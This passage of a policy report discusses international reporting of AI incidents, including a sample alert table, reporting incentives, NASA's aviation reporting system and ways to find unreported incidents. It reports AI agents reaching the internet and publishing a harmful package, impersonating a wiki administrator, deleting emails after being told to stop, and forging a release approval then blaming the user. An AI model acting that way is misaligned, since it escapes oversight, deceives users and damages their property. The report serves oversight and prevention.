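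Splitting up a task can also hide an incident. The hackers who used Claude Code divided their attack into steps that looked harmless, and Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that no single step would clearly be reportable under the draft guidelines. They want the guidelines to cover interactions between systems and cumulative harm, and to let researchers, users and whistleblowers submit reports.

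The fuel and trading examples make a weaker case for a new AI body, because competition and financial regulators already deal with such markets. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a noticeboard is a better example, because a reviewer looking at a single edit might have seen nothing worth reporting. But all of those agents apparently came from one developer, which could have found the pattern by itself. If they had come from five developers, perhaps only the wiki's owner could have found it.

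Gomez and colleagues distinguish three reasons why agents may act alike: they share a component, someone directs them, or they react to one another. The reason affects who should receive an alert. If the agents share a faulty component, its supplier can fix it. If someone is directing them, the companies whose models that person uses can cut off access. If they are reacting to one another, fixing one agent may achieve nothing, and the alert should go to whoever runs the venue where they interact, such as a stock exchange that can halt trading. Investigators can check which reason applies by removing the shared component or signal. If the behaviour continues, the agents are probably sustaining it by reacting to one another.

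### A filled-in alert

The invented alert below concerns the software package and assumes that no owner has found any damage. It gives a separate confidence level for each claim, because a single rating of "medium" would hide that some claims are nearly certain. It also distinguishes between closing an alert, when the recipients have fixed the problem, and withdrawing it, when the warning turns out to be wrong. A withdrawal should go to everyone who received the alert and explain the error, so that they can resume any work they stopped.

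| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Alert, first version, 12 March 2027 |
| Event | During a cybersecurity test, a US developer's model reached the internet and published a harmful package in a public software library. The package ran on 15 machines in four countries before the library removed it. |
| Known harm | None so far. The owners of 11 machines have checked them; the other four have not replied. |
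| Reason for the alert | Near miss. At least two other developers, in Britain and France, use the same test supplier. |
| High confidence | The model published the package. The developer's logs match the library's records. |
| Medium confidence | The supplier's standard setup allowed the internet access. Only one customer has checked. |
| Low confidence | Other customers have had similar incidents. Nobody has searched their records yet. |
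| Source | The developer's report, sent through the US authority. Apart from the library's records, no outsider has checked it. |
| Addressees | Authorities in the United States, Britain, France and the countries with affected machines; the supplier; the supplier's other customers, through their national authorities |
| Requested action | Within 48 hours, check test machines for internet access and pause tests on any that have it. Within 14 days, search old test runs for outside connections. |
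| Withheld | The attack technique, the developer's name and the names of the machines' owners |
| Escalate if | A customer finds a break-in still under way that needs action abroad to contain, or an owner confirms severe harm. |
| Withdraw if | Records show that the developer's own staff opened the internet connection and that the supplier's standard setup blocks it. |
| Close when | All the supplier's customers have fixed their machines and finished their searches, and the four remaining owners have replied. |
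| Next review | 26 March 2027, then every two weeks until the hub closes or withdraws the alert |

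## Giving developers and states reasons to report

The invented alert about the software package was possible only because the developer reported an incident that nobody had traced to the company. Reporting exposes a company to bad publicity, lawsuits and questions from regulators, while most of the benefit goes to other companies and their users. Mengesha finds the same imbalance in crisis preparation generally: a few companies bear the costs, and the benefits are spread so widely that everyone does too little.

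### When reporting pays

A short calculation shows when a company that cares only about its own losses would report. Let *R* be what the company loses when an incident becomes known, *B* what it gains by reporting, *F* the extra penalty for concealment, and *d* the chance that someone discovers the incident anyway. A company that reports loses *R* − *B*. A company that stays silent loses *R* + *F* if someone finds out and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is *d*(*R* + *F*). Reporting pays when

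*R* − *B* < *d*(*R* + *F*), which means *d* > (*R* − *B*) / (*R* + *F*).

| Situation | *R* | *B* | *F* | Reporting pays if *d* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 10 | 0 | 20 | 1/3 |
| Penalty and a benefit | 10 | 4 | 20 | 1/5 |
| Double penalty | 10 | 0 | 40 | 1/5 |

In this example, a benefit of 4 has the same effect as adding 20 to the penalties. This helps an international hub, which can't fine anyone but can offer benefits.

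Penalties do least to encourage reporting when an incident is unlikely to be discovered. If an incident happens inside an unreleased model and *d* is only 5%, *F* would have to exceed 190 to make reporting cheaper than concealment, assuming reporting brings no benefit. Legal limits on fines make this harder. If a report would cost a company $10 million, and California's maximum of $1 million were the only extra penalty, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeded 91%.

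The calculation assumes that the company knows it has an incident to report. OpenAI's responders did not know this in June 2026. In such cases, published examples of reportable events and someone to call for advice would help more than a larger reward.

It also treats a company as one person. An engineer who finds an incident may not want to get a colleague into trouble or delay a release that the team has worked on. Loyalty can also make secrecy harder, because whistleblowers raise *d*.

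Reporting also harms a company less once its rivals have reported, because the company no longer looks unusually careless. If *R* falls from 10 to 5 as a result, the required chance of discovery falls from 33% to 20%. This may partly explain why Anthropic disclosed its incidents so soon after OpenAI.

The most serious gap is that a company can choose not to look for incidents. It can't conceal an incident it doesn't know about, so a higher penalty for concealment makes ignorance more attractive. Searching old test runs also costs money and is likely to reveal only problems.

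### How pilots report their mistakes to NASA

US aviation has the best-known solution. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

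The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots did not trust it. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, they had reason to be suspicious. The FAA had collected reports of near collisions from 1968 to 1971, but after about a year it withdrew the immunity it had promised. The number of reports fell sharply, and the scheme collapsed.

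In April 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA's own earlier programme had apparently also offered to waive penalties, so much of the increase probably came from having an independent body receive the reports.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report is now handled:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
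2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They send reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. NASA returns the dated strip to the reporter, removes identifying details from the report and destroys the original.
5. Analysts combine reports of the same event and add the most useful ones to a public database. If they see a hazard, they alert an organisation that can fix it, because NASA has no authority to do so.

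The strip makes it possible to combine confidentiality with immunity. The FAA may not ask NASA for a report or use one to punish anybody, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. But it may hear of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. The pilot can then produce the strip as proof of having reported. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

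- The violation was accidental.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no evidence that the pilot is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023. The yearly total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, but had almost recovered by 2023. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports.

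These figures show that people are willing to report, but they don't measure how many crashes the reports have prevented. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports it receives. An AI hub that copied the system would need a way to check serious claims before other countries acted on them.

### What would have to change for AI

Pilots value immunity because the FAA can ground them. A hub that imposes no fines cannot offer immunity, so national authorities would have to promise it, much as the FAA did when it brought in NASA to collect pilots' reports.

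Confidentiality would also be harder to protect. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a detailed account of an incident could easily identify the company. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to support the ASRS only after the FAA removed the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from its database. A hub could not remove the equivalent details, because it needs to know whether the same AI model keeps failing. It could store the names in a restricted file and leave them out of its alerts, but a leak would do more damage than it would at NASA.

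In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose protecting AI companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly and were not wilfully negligent. They compare 11 reporting systems, most of them run by US agencies. Four, including the ASRS and the systems for drug and vaccine side effects, shield at least some reporters from civil liability. Three offer no protection, including California's system for data breaches. Voluntary systems can miss many events even with protection, so Gailmard and colleagues would require developers to report a narrow set of severe incidents and leave other reports voluntary.

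The ASRS time limit starts when a pilot should have known about a mistake, so a pilot can't gain time by pretending not to have noticed it. This rule could cause problems if applied to AI companies. Evidence of Anthropic's January incident sat in its records until August. If a regulator decided that Anthropic should have known in January, a search of old records would only uncover incidents for which immunity had already expired, giving companies another reason not to search. A regulator could instead promise immunity for anything a company finds in regular searches on an agreed schedule, and refuse it to companies that don't search.

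Penalties would still have some role, because immunity gives companies a reason to report only if they could otherwise be penalised. But penalties can lower the quality of reports while increasing their number. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, warns that purely mandatory systems can produce poor reports that companies write only to comply. Such a report might satisfy a regulator without giving another developer enough information to avoid the same failure.

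### Warnings and credit in return

A hub can also reward companies for reporting by giving them information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others. Participating developers would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with each other, but would give commercially sensitive details of how they build their models only to governments.

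The value of this reward depends on how many companies take part. Suppose each developer contributes one warning for every warning it receives from another member, and each warning is worth 0.8 in the units used above. With five other members, a company gains 4 from its report, and the required chance of discovery is 20%. With only one other member, it gains 0.8, and the required chance is 31%, only slightly lower than with no reward. The hub would therefore need several large developers to join at about the same time.

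Under strict reciprocity, the British developer in the software package example would not receive the warning about its test supplier if it had never reported anything, and its model might then break into someone else's systems. The hub should therefore send urgent warnings to everyone at risk and reserve extras, such as detailed analyses and test tools, for contributors. It should also count a documented search that found nothing as a contribution, because otherwise careful companies with few incidents to report would receive less than careless ones.

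Public credit is easier to give, but there is less evidence that it works. The FAA treats a report as a sign of a constructive attitude, but it also waives penalties. Mengesha suggests more substantial rewards for companies that file good crisis plans, including lighter regulation, access to public computing resources and eligibility for government contracts. Governments could offer the same rewards for good incident reports.

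Credit should depend on how promptly and fully a company reports, because ranking companies by their number of incidents would make the most honest one look the most dangerous. Even a full report can bring bad publicity, as OpenAI found in August 2026, when news coverage of its breach turned to the warning signs it had missed. A hub can't prevent this, but it could publish comparisons showing which companies found their own incidents and which waited for outsiders to find them.

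### Sharing between competitors

AI companies already exchange some warnings. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes listed in the agreement, such as testing models or improving safeguards, and not to compete.

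In the first year of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing arrangement, members exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and information about security vulnerabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this led to safety improvements, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much members shared or held back. It plans to try the arrangement with non-member developers.

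Companies share most readily when they have a common opponent. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models by training on the outputs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials estimated that such copying cost billions of dollars in profit a year. In the calculation, *B* was high and *R* was low, because a company that reports an attack on itself has little to be ashamed of.

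The agreement may cover a developer's own accidents under dangerous capabilities, which include a model's ability to act autonomously, but the Forum's examples are mostly about attacks and misuse. Reports of such accidents could also help other members. If OpenAI had warned them when its agents first reached the internet in May, Anthropic might have searched its old test runs weeks earlier.

The Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing creates a duty to report to the government. That is plausible, but a rule that sharing removes the duty would be worse, because a company could tell its competitors about a serious incident and then avoid reporting it by claiming that the information was protected. The simplest rule is that sharing neither creates nor removes a duty to report.

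Antitrust law may also discourage companies from sharing incident information, because competitors that exchange it or agree on a common response could be accused of forming a cartel. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The Future Society wants governments to create antitrust safe harbours so that companies can exchange incident details, near misses and fixes.

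Incident reports probably don't need a full antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which US antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. A report that a supplier's test machines can reach the internet is similar, and it can leave out prices, customers and release dates, which would be much riskier to exchange. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any AI lab with concerns, and companies can ask the department to review a proposed arrangement in advance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argues that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

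The case for guidance is stronger because, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. The article also argues that companies which jointly set safety standards can influence when a rival may release its model. A hub would reduce this danger if companies reported to it separately and each decided alone how to respond to a warning. An agreement to jointly delay their next models would go well beyond incident reporting, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing US safe harbours would only partly protect it.

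**Liability** is harder to remove, because a hub's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind a court. If a patient sues over a wrong dose, the patient's lawyers will want the developer's incident report. Legislators could bar the report as evidence while leaving the hospital's records and the developer's logs available. The patient would be no worse off than if the developer had not reported, and the developer would have less to fear from reporting frankly.

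### Does immunity protect wrongdoers?

The FAA itself raised this objection in 1979, when a single report to NASA protected everyone involved in the incident. Langhorne Bond, the agency's head, proposed to abolish the immunity and keep only the confidentiality. Eisenbraun quotes him as saying, "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but immunity blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule.

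Pilots, controllers and a congressional subcommittee opposed the change. The subcommittee's chairman, John Burton, found that about 28% of the actions had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. He found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40%. If these shares apply to the 116 actions and don't overlap, about 37 cases over two years had neither problem. Only about 3% of reports concerned possible enforcement matters, while about 70% contained information about human error that pilots might not have given to anyone else.

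The two sides compromised. Immunity now protects only the person who reports, the FAA can complete its investigation, and a violation in the previous five years removes the protection (at first, any violation since 1975 did). The number of reports kept growing for decades, so the system evidently did not need the broader immunity. The collapse of the earlier scheme is still a warning against removing immunity altogether.

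AI companies might be better than pilots at exploiting such a rule, because they have lawyers who could file a report after every doubtful event. Immunity could also make companies less careful. Suppose a safeguard costs 6 and would prevent an incident that costs the company 10. The company has a reason to buy the safeguard, but not if immunity reduces the cost of the incident to 4.

A fine doesn't deter anyone if the regulator never learns of the incident. Companies that report could be immune from fines for accidental near misses and minor harm, but still have to pay for repairs and compensation. Deaths, deliberate violations and repeated failures with the same cause would stay under ordinary law. Confidentiality should also have limits, because people whose data or health an incident has affected need to know about it, even if the public never learns the company's name.

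### Why states might stay silent

Governments may hide incidents to protect a domestic company, conceal a weakness from a rival or avoid restrictions by other countries. No one can easily fine them for not reporting them, so *F* may be little more than a loss of trust.

South Africa faced travel bans after it told the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November 2021 about the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the EU, the United States and others soon imposed their own restrictions, against WHO advice. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa's report. The United States kept its ban until 31 December,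 by which time Omicron was the most common variant there.

South Africa reported anyway, perhaps because its scientists wanted to warn others and because another country would soon have found the variant. It is hard to know whether the bans have made other governments more secretive, since an outbreak that nobody reports leaves little evidence. But the bans show that a country can suffer because its laboratories are good at detecting new variants. Similarly, if a country reported that AI agents running in its data centres had broken into foreign networks, other countries might block traffic from those data centres, even though the same agents might also be running elsewhere.

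Suppose that *R* is 10 for a state and *F* is only 5. Without any benefit for reporting, reporting is the better choice if the chance of discovery exceeds 67%. If other governments promise to restrict only the faulty system, and only until someone fixes it, a state that reports might lose 6 less. The required chance would then be 27%. The promise would have to be more specific than the International Health Regulations, which limited travel restrictions but did not stop the Omicron bans. For example, governments could agree that any restriction following an AI alert ends after 14 days unless the government imposing it publishes evidence that the danger continues.

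Indonesia objected that it was supplying information and getting too little in return. By early 2007 it had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Like other countries, it sent virus samples to WHO laboratories for free, and the laboratories made them available to vaccine manufacturers. When Indonesia learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, it stopped sending samples. It argued that it was helping to create vaccines it might be unable to afford. Without the samples, the WHO could not properly monitor whether the virus was becoming more transmissible between people.

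After four years of negotiations, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, a vaccine manufacturer that receives samples must sign a contract with the WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. It can promise, for instance, to donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, or to reserve at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the WHO's laboratory network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, half of what the network costs to run. The framework covers no other diseases, and no flu pandemic has yet tested the promises about vaccines.

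An AI hub will need a similar bargain with countries that have many users but no leading developers. Their hospitals, schools and police may see harm that a developer in California can't, especially in languages its staff don't speak. In exchange for reports, developers could promise to fix faults in those languages too and give local authorities free access to testing tools. These countries would have less leverage than Indonesia did, because a vaccine manufacturer needs a virus sample more than an AI developer needs one country's incident report. They would do better to negotiate together, before they start sending reports.

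## Finding incidents that nobody reported

Even with better rewards for reporting, a company may miss an incident or prefer to stay silent, so an international hub also needs evidence it can get without the developer's consent. This evidence can come from news stories, court records, victims, companies that build on a model, security researchers, users' posts and whistleblowers. In 2026, for example, Hugging Face's logs and the edit history of a German wiki recorded what OpenAI's agents had done.

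### How news stories become records

The largest collection is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost fully automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the daily routine:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
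2. A small language model discards events that seem to involve no harm or danger. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
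5. The same model compares the event with the ten most similar records and merges it with any that match.

The system collects articles for only four days after an event, and later ones are likely to become a separate record. That is a problem for stories that come out slowly, such as OpenAI's breach, which was still producing news six weeks after Hugging Face's first announcement.

The hazard label is also applied very loosely. Of the first 17 records dated 1 December 2026 in the OECD's *AIM*, six are labelled hazards. Four of these are warnings or stress tests about the economy and the financial system, and a fifth is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. A hub looking for near misses would have to discard all five. Two of the 17 records cover the same break-in at Canadian government networks, and one of them also covers a British test in which OpenAI's models broke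 into a simulated network.

The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a published report through an online form. Editors review the submissions and file all reports of one event under a single incident number. The reports don't have to come from newspapers. In September 2026 its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page included a California prosecutor's press release about a police officer who had used licence-plate readers to track a woman.

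The same page lists a knife attack on three boys in Zürich in October 2024. According to the indictment, the attacker used ChatGPT to plan it. The case entered the database almost two years after the attack. Court records can reveal an AI system's role because prosecutors can search a suspect's devices, but the records come far too late to warn anyone. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its own monitor.

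A third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The tracker does not find new incidents, but it lets researchers compare years. For example, the share of incidents that someone caused deliberately rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all incidents. The Initiative says its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the full study.

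Both databases are growing. The OECD monitor held about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 at the start of December, or roughly 33 new records a day. Incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the growth may reflect more stories about AI.

The AI Incident Database is smaller. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new records for August to October 2025. There were 108 and 109 in the next two quarters, and Atherton counts 148 for May to July 2026. By 19 September, the database's record numbers had reached 1697.

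These figures show when editors added a record, which may be years after the event. In early 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and found a series of fake advertisements, some from 2023 and 2024, in which AI-generated versions of local doctors and celebrities promoted medical products. The resulting jump in Balkan records does not show whether such fraud was increasing there.

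### Searching users' posts

Many incidents are too technical or too minor for the press. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looks for them on X, where software developers often post screenshots of an AI system misbehaving. Its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds, focuses on "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. It also counts related behaviour, such as ignoring instructions. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how it works:

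1. Software collects posts that mention an AI system, contain a word suggesting deception or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. It found 3,391,950 between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.
2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the text and images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts at least a 5, which requires clear evidence and no equally plausible innocent explanation.
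4. The researchers merge posts about the same event. This left 698 incidents.

In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Claude invented a message approving a website's release, released the site, and told the user that they had sent the message. Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of these cases.

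Merging posts about the same incident was difficult. A single case of deleted emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. In another case, the software combined six posts about six different events in which Claude deleted data, and the researchers had to separate them by hand.

The scoring seems fairly reliable. On 52 test posts, the model's agreement with two experts' consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. But the researchers used the same posts to choose the best of nine models, so 0.77 may be slightly too high. The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the cut-off to 6 would have left 182.

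Posts can be faked or leave out what the user asked for. Links to shared conversations are more reliable than screenshots because users can't edit them. Even a genuine transcript may show an ordinary mistake rather than scheming, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder because it misunderstood its instructions. The difference matters less for a hub than for research on scheming, because deleted files are an incident either way.

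Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more complaints alone don't explain the increase. It could still reflect wider use of agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cannot calculate the rate of incidents per conversation, because only developers know how many conversations took place.

Later figures make the trend less clear. The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) treats July as a record, although the observatory had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. June's figure must have been about half of that, so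 the number fell in the spring before it recovered. July's rise is therefore weak evidence of a lasting increase.

The main advantage of this method is speed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think posts could reveal an incident within minutes, while developers have days to report under EU rules. A hub could run the same search on Reddit and developers' forums, and in more languages. It should treat the results as leads and ask the person who posted, or the developer, for the original records.

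### Researchers, business customers and whistleblowers

AI agents that act on the internet leave traces on other people's systems. The researchers who studied the German wiki could work from its edits without access to OpenAI. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, quotes their finding that the agents began editing under an administrator's name on 26 May. The agents had created an account whose name looked identical to the administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. Public code repositories and software registries hold similar traces, and a hub could pay researchers to search them regularly instead of waiting for somebody to find a case by chance.

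People inside AI companies have better evidence of incidents than outsiders do, but they take a greater risk by reporting them. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the EU AI Office has opened for reporting violations.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Violations involving AI systems that the Office supervises, except the duties of general-purpose model providers | No |
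| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers and contractors | Suspected violations by providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises | Yes |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including the duty to report incidents | No |

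The whistleblower tool has a secure inbox through which the Office can ask further questions without learning the person's name, since a first message rarely contains everything an investigator needs. But if only five people knew about an incident, the developer could still identify the whistleblower from a detailed description, so the Office has to word its questions to the developer carefully.

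The downstream channel suits a firm that keeps finding the same fault in its product and suspects that the model's developer is hiding the cause. But the firm must sign the complaint, and it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

Outsiders have the weakest position. A victim or independent researcher who believes that a developer failed to report a serious incident under Article 55 cannot use any of the three channels to complain. They can still write to the AI Office informally or go to the press. A hub could accept evidence from anyone through its own form and forward it to the AI Office, which has the power to demand the developer's records.

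### What open sources rarely show

The databases contain few incidents from Africa. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has about 18% of the world's population. Lower use of AI probably explains part of the difference. But most of the African records concern deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are easy to see, and incidents in the continent's hospitals, banks and police forces are probably going unrecorded.

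This gap affects other continents too. Iradukunda cites a July 2026 report that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to plan attacks and design weapons, and had found ways around their safeguards. The same models are available almost everywhere. Safeguards also tend to work less well in languages with little training data, and local speakers are the most likely to notice. Paying African journalists and researchers to document incidents would probably add more new information than another search of English-language news.

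Press attention creates a different bias. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's news into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others only intermittent coverage. A shrinking share may mean that a problem is under control, or that journalists have lost interest in it. Journalists will report a single celebrity deepfake, but they will report unfair credit scores only if somebody collects hundreds of cases.

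Published accounts are also often unclear about what AI had to do with the harm. *AIM* includes a case of people uncovering hidden personal data about 507 individuals in South Korean parole records, using AI tools "and simple copy-paste methods". If copying and pasting was enough, the real fault was in the documents. *AIM* also includes lawsuits as incidents while the claims are still allegations. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. A hub should record how sure it is of each of these, as it would in an alert.

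The largest gap is in reports of incidents involving unreleased models. In the MIT tracker, incidents from before a system's release never make up more than a few percent of a year's total. Apart from developers, whistleblowers are often the only source of information about these incidents.

### Estimating what both lists missed

A hub with one list of incidents from developers and another from open sources can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, using a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish in the lake.

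Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers report 60 incidents in a year and open sources reveal 40, with 12 on both lists. Developers therefore reported 12 of the 40 incidents that open sources found, or 30%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is

60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

| | Found by open sources | Not found by open sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by developers | 12 | 48 | 60 |
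| Not reported by developers | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two lists contain 88 different incidents, and an estimated 112 more are on neither. The hub can immediately ask the responsible authority whether the developer knew about the 28 incidents that only open sources found. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents appear on both lists. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives a 95% range of about 117 to 265 for the total number of incidents.

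Outsiders can't do this calculation with real data, because authorities keep developers' reports confidential. Comparing the OECD's monitor with the AI Incident Database wouldn't help much, since both depend mainly on the news.

Mistakes in the lists can make the estimate too high. If analysts overlook four of the 12 matches, perhaps because a Californian report doesn't name the model, the result rises to 300. If 10 of the 28 incidents found only in open sources are fakes or duplicates, the correct calculation is 60 × 30 / 12, or 150.

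A more serious error makes the estimate too low. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But a dramatic break-in attracts journalists and leaves the developer little choice but to report it, while a subtle fault may appear on neither list. In the next example, the lists have the same totals as before.

| | Actual number | Reported by developers | Found by open sources | On both lists |
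|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous incidents | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Quiet incidents | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The formula still gives 200, less than half of the true number. Most of the matches come from the conspicuous incidents, so developers appear to report 30% of all incidents, although they report only 10% of the quiet ones. Analysts can reduce the error by estimating each group separately, which here gives the correct totals of 40 conspicuous incidents and 400 quiet ones. But the estimate for quiet incidents is based on only two matches, and a third would lower it from 400 to 267.

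Entries on one list can also come from another. The OECD's record of the Hugging Face breach dates from the day of OpenAI's announcement, and the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single record based on news of the observatory's July count. If journalists learned of six of the 12 shared incidents only because developers announced them, removing those six leaves 34 incidents from open sources, six of which match, and the estimate becomes 60 × 34 / 6 = 340. That may be too high, because journalists might have discovered some of the six anyway. The hub should calculate both figures and note which source reported each shared incident first.

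Whistleblowers' reports should stay off the open-source list for this purpose. Insiders mostly reveal incidents their company has concealed, so their reports would rarely match the developer's and would raise the estimate.

No version of the formula can count incidents that neither list could contain. If a lender's biased model turned down 500 people and nobody noticed, the figures would still be 60, 40 and 12. Incidents in unreleased models are nearly as hard to estimate, because developers can report them but open sources almost never find them. Suppose 20 of the 60 reports concern unreleased models. The other 40 give an estimate of 40 × 40 / 12, or about 133 incidents in released models, which means developers reported about 30% of them. If developers report the same share of incidents in unreleased models, there are about 67 such incidents, for a total of 200. If they report only 10%,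 there are 200 such incidents, for a total of about 333. We can't tell from the open-source list which rate is right.

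## Checking a report without entering the developer's premises

Estimates of unreported incidents are no more reliable than the reports they start from. The invented alert about the harmful software package, for instance, relied almost entirely on the developer's own account. A hub that can't send inspectors has to find other ways to check whether such an account is true, whether it covers the whole incident, and whether the developer left out other incidents.

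Each question requires more records than the one before. An analyst needs the records of one software library to check that the package ran on 15 machines. Finding out whether the model did anything else during the incident requires a log of everything it did in that test. Ruling out other incidents requires a search of everything the developer's models have done anywhere.

Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure was true but incomplete, since it omitted the deleted records and missed the fourth incident. Whether OpenAI left out other incidents is now partly a matter for a court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company and alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is unproven and depends on what the state counts as a loss of control.

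The table lists six remote checks, starting with the cheapest.

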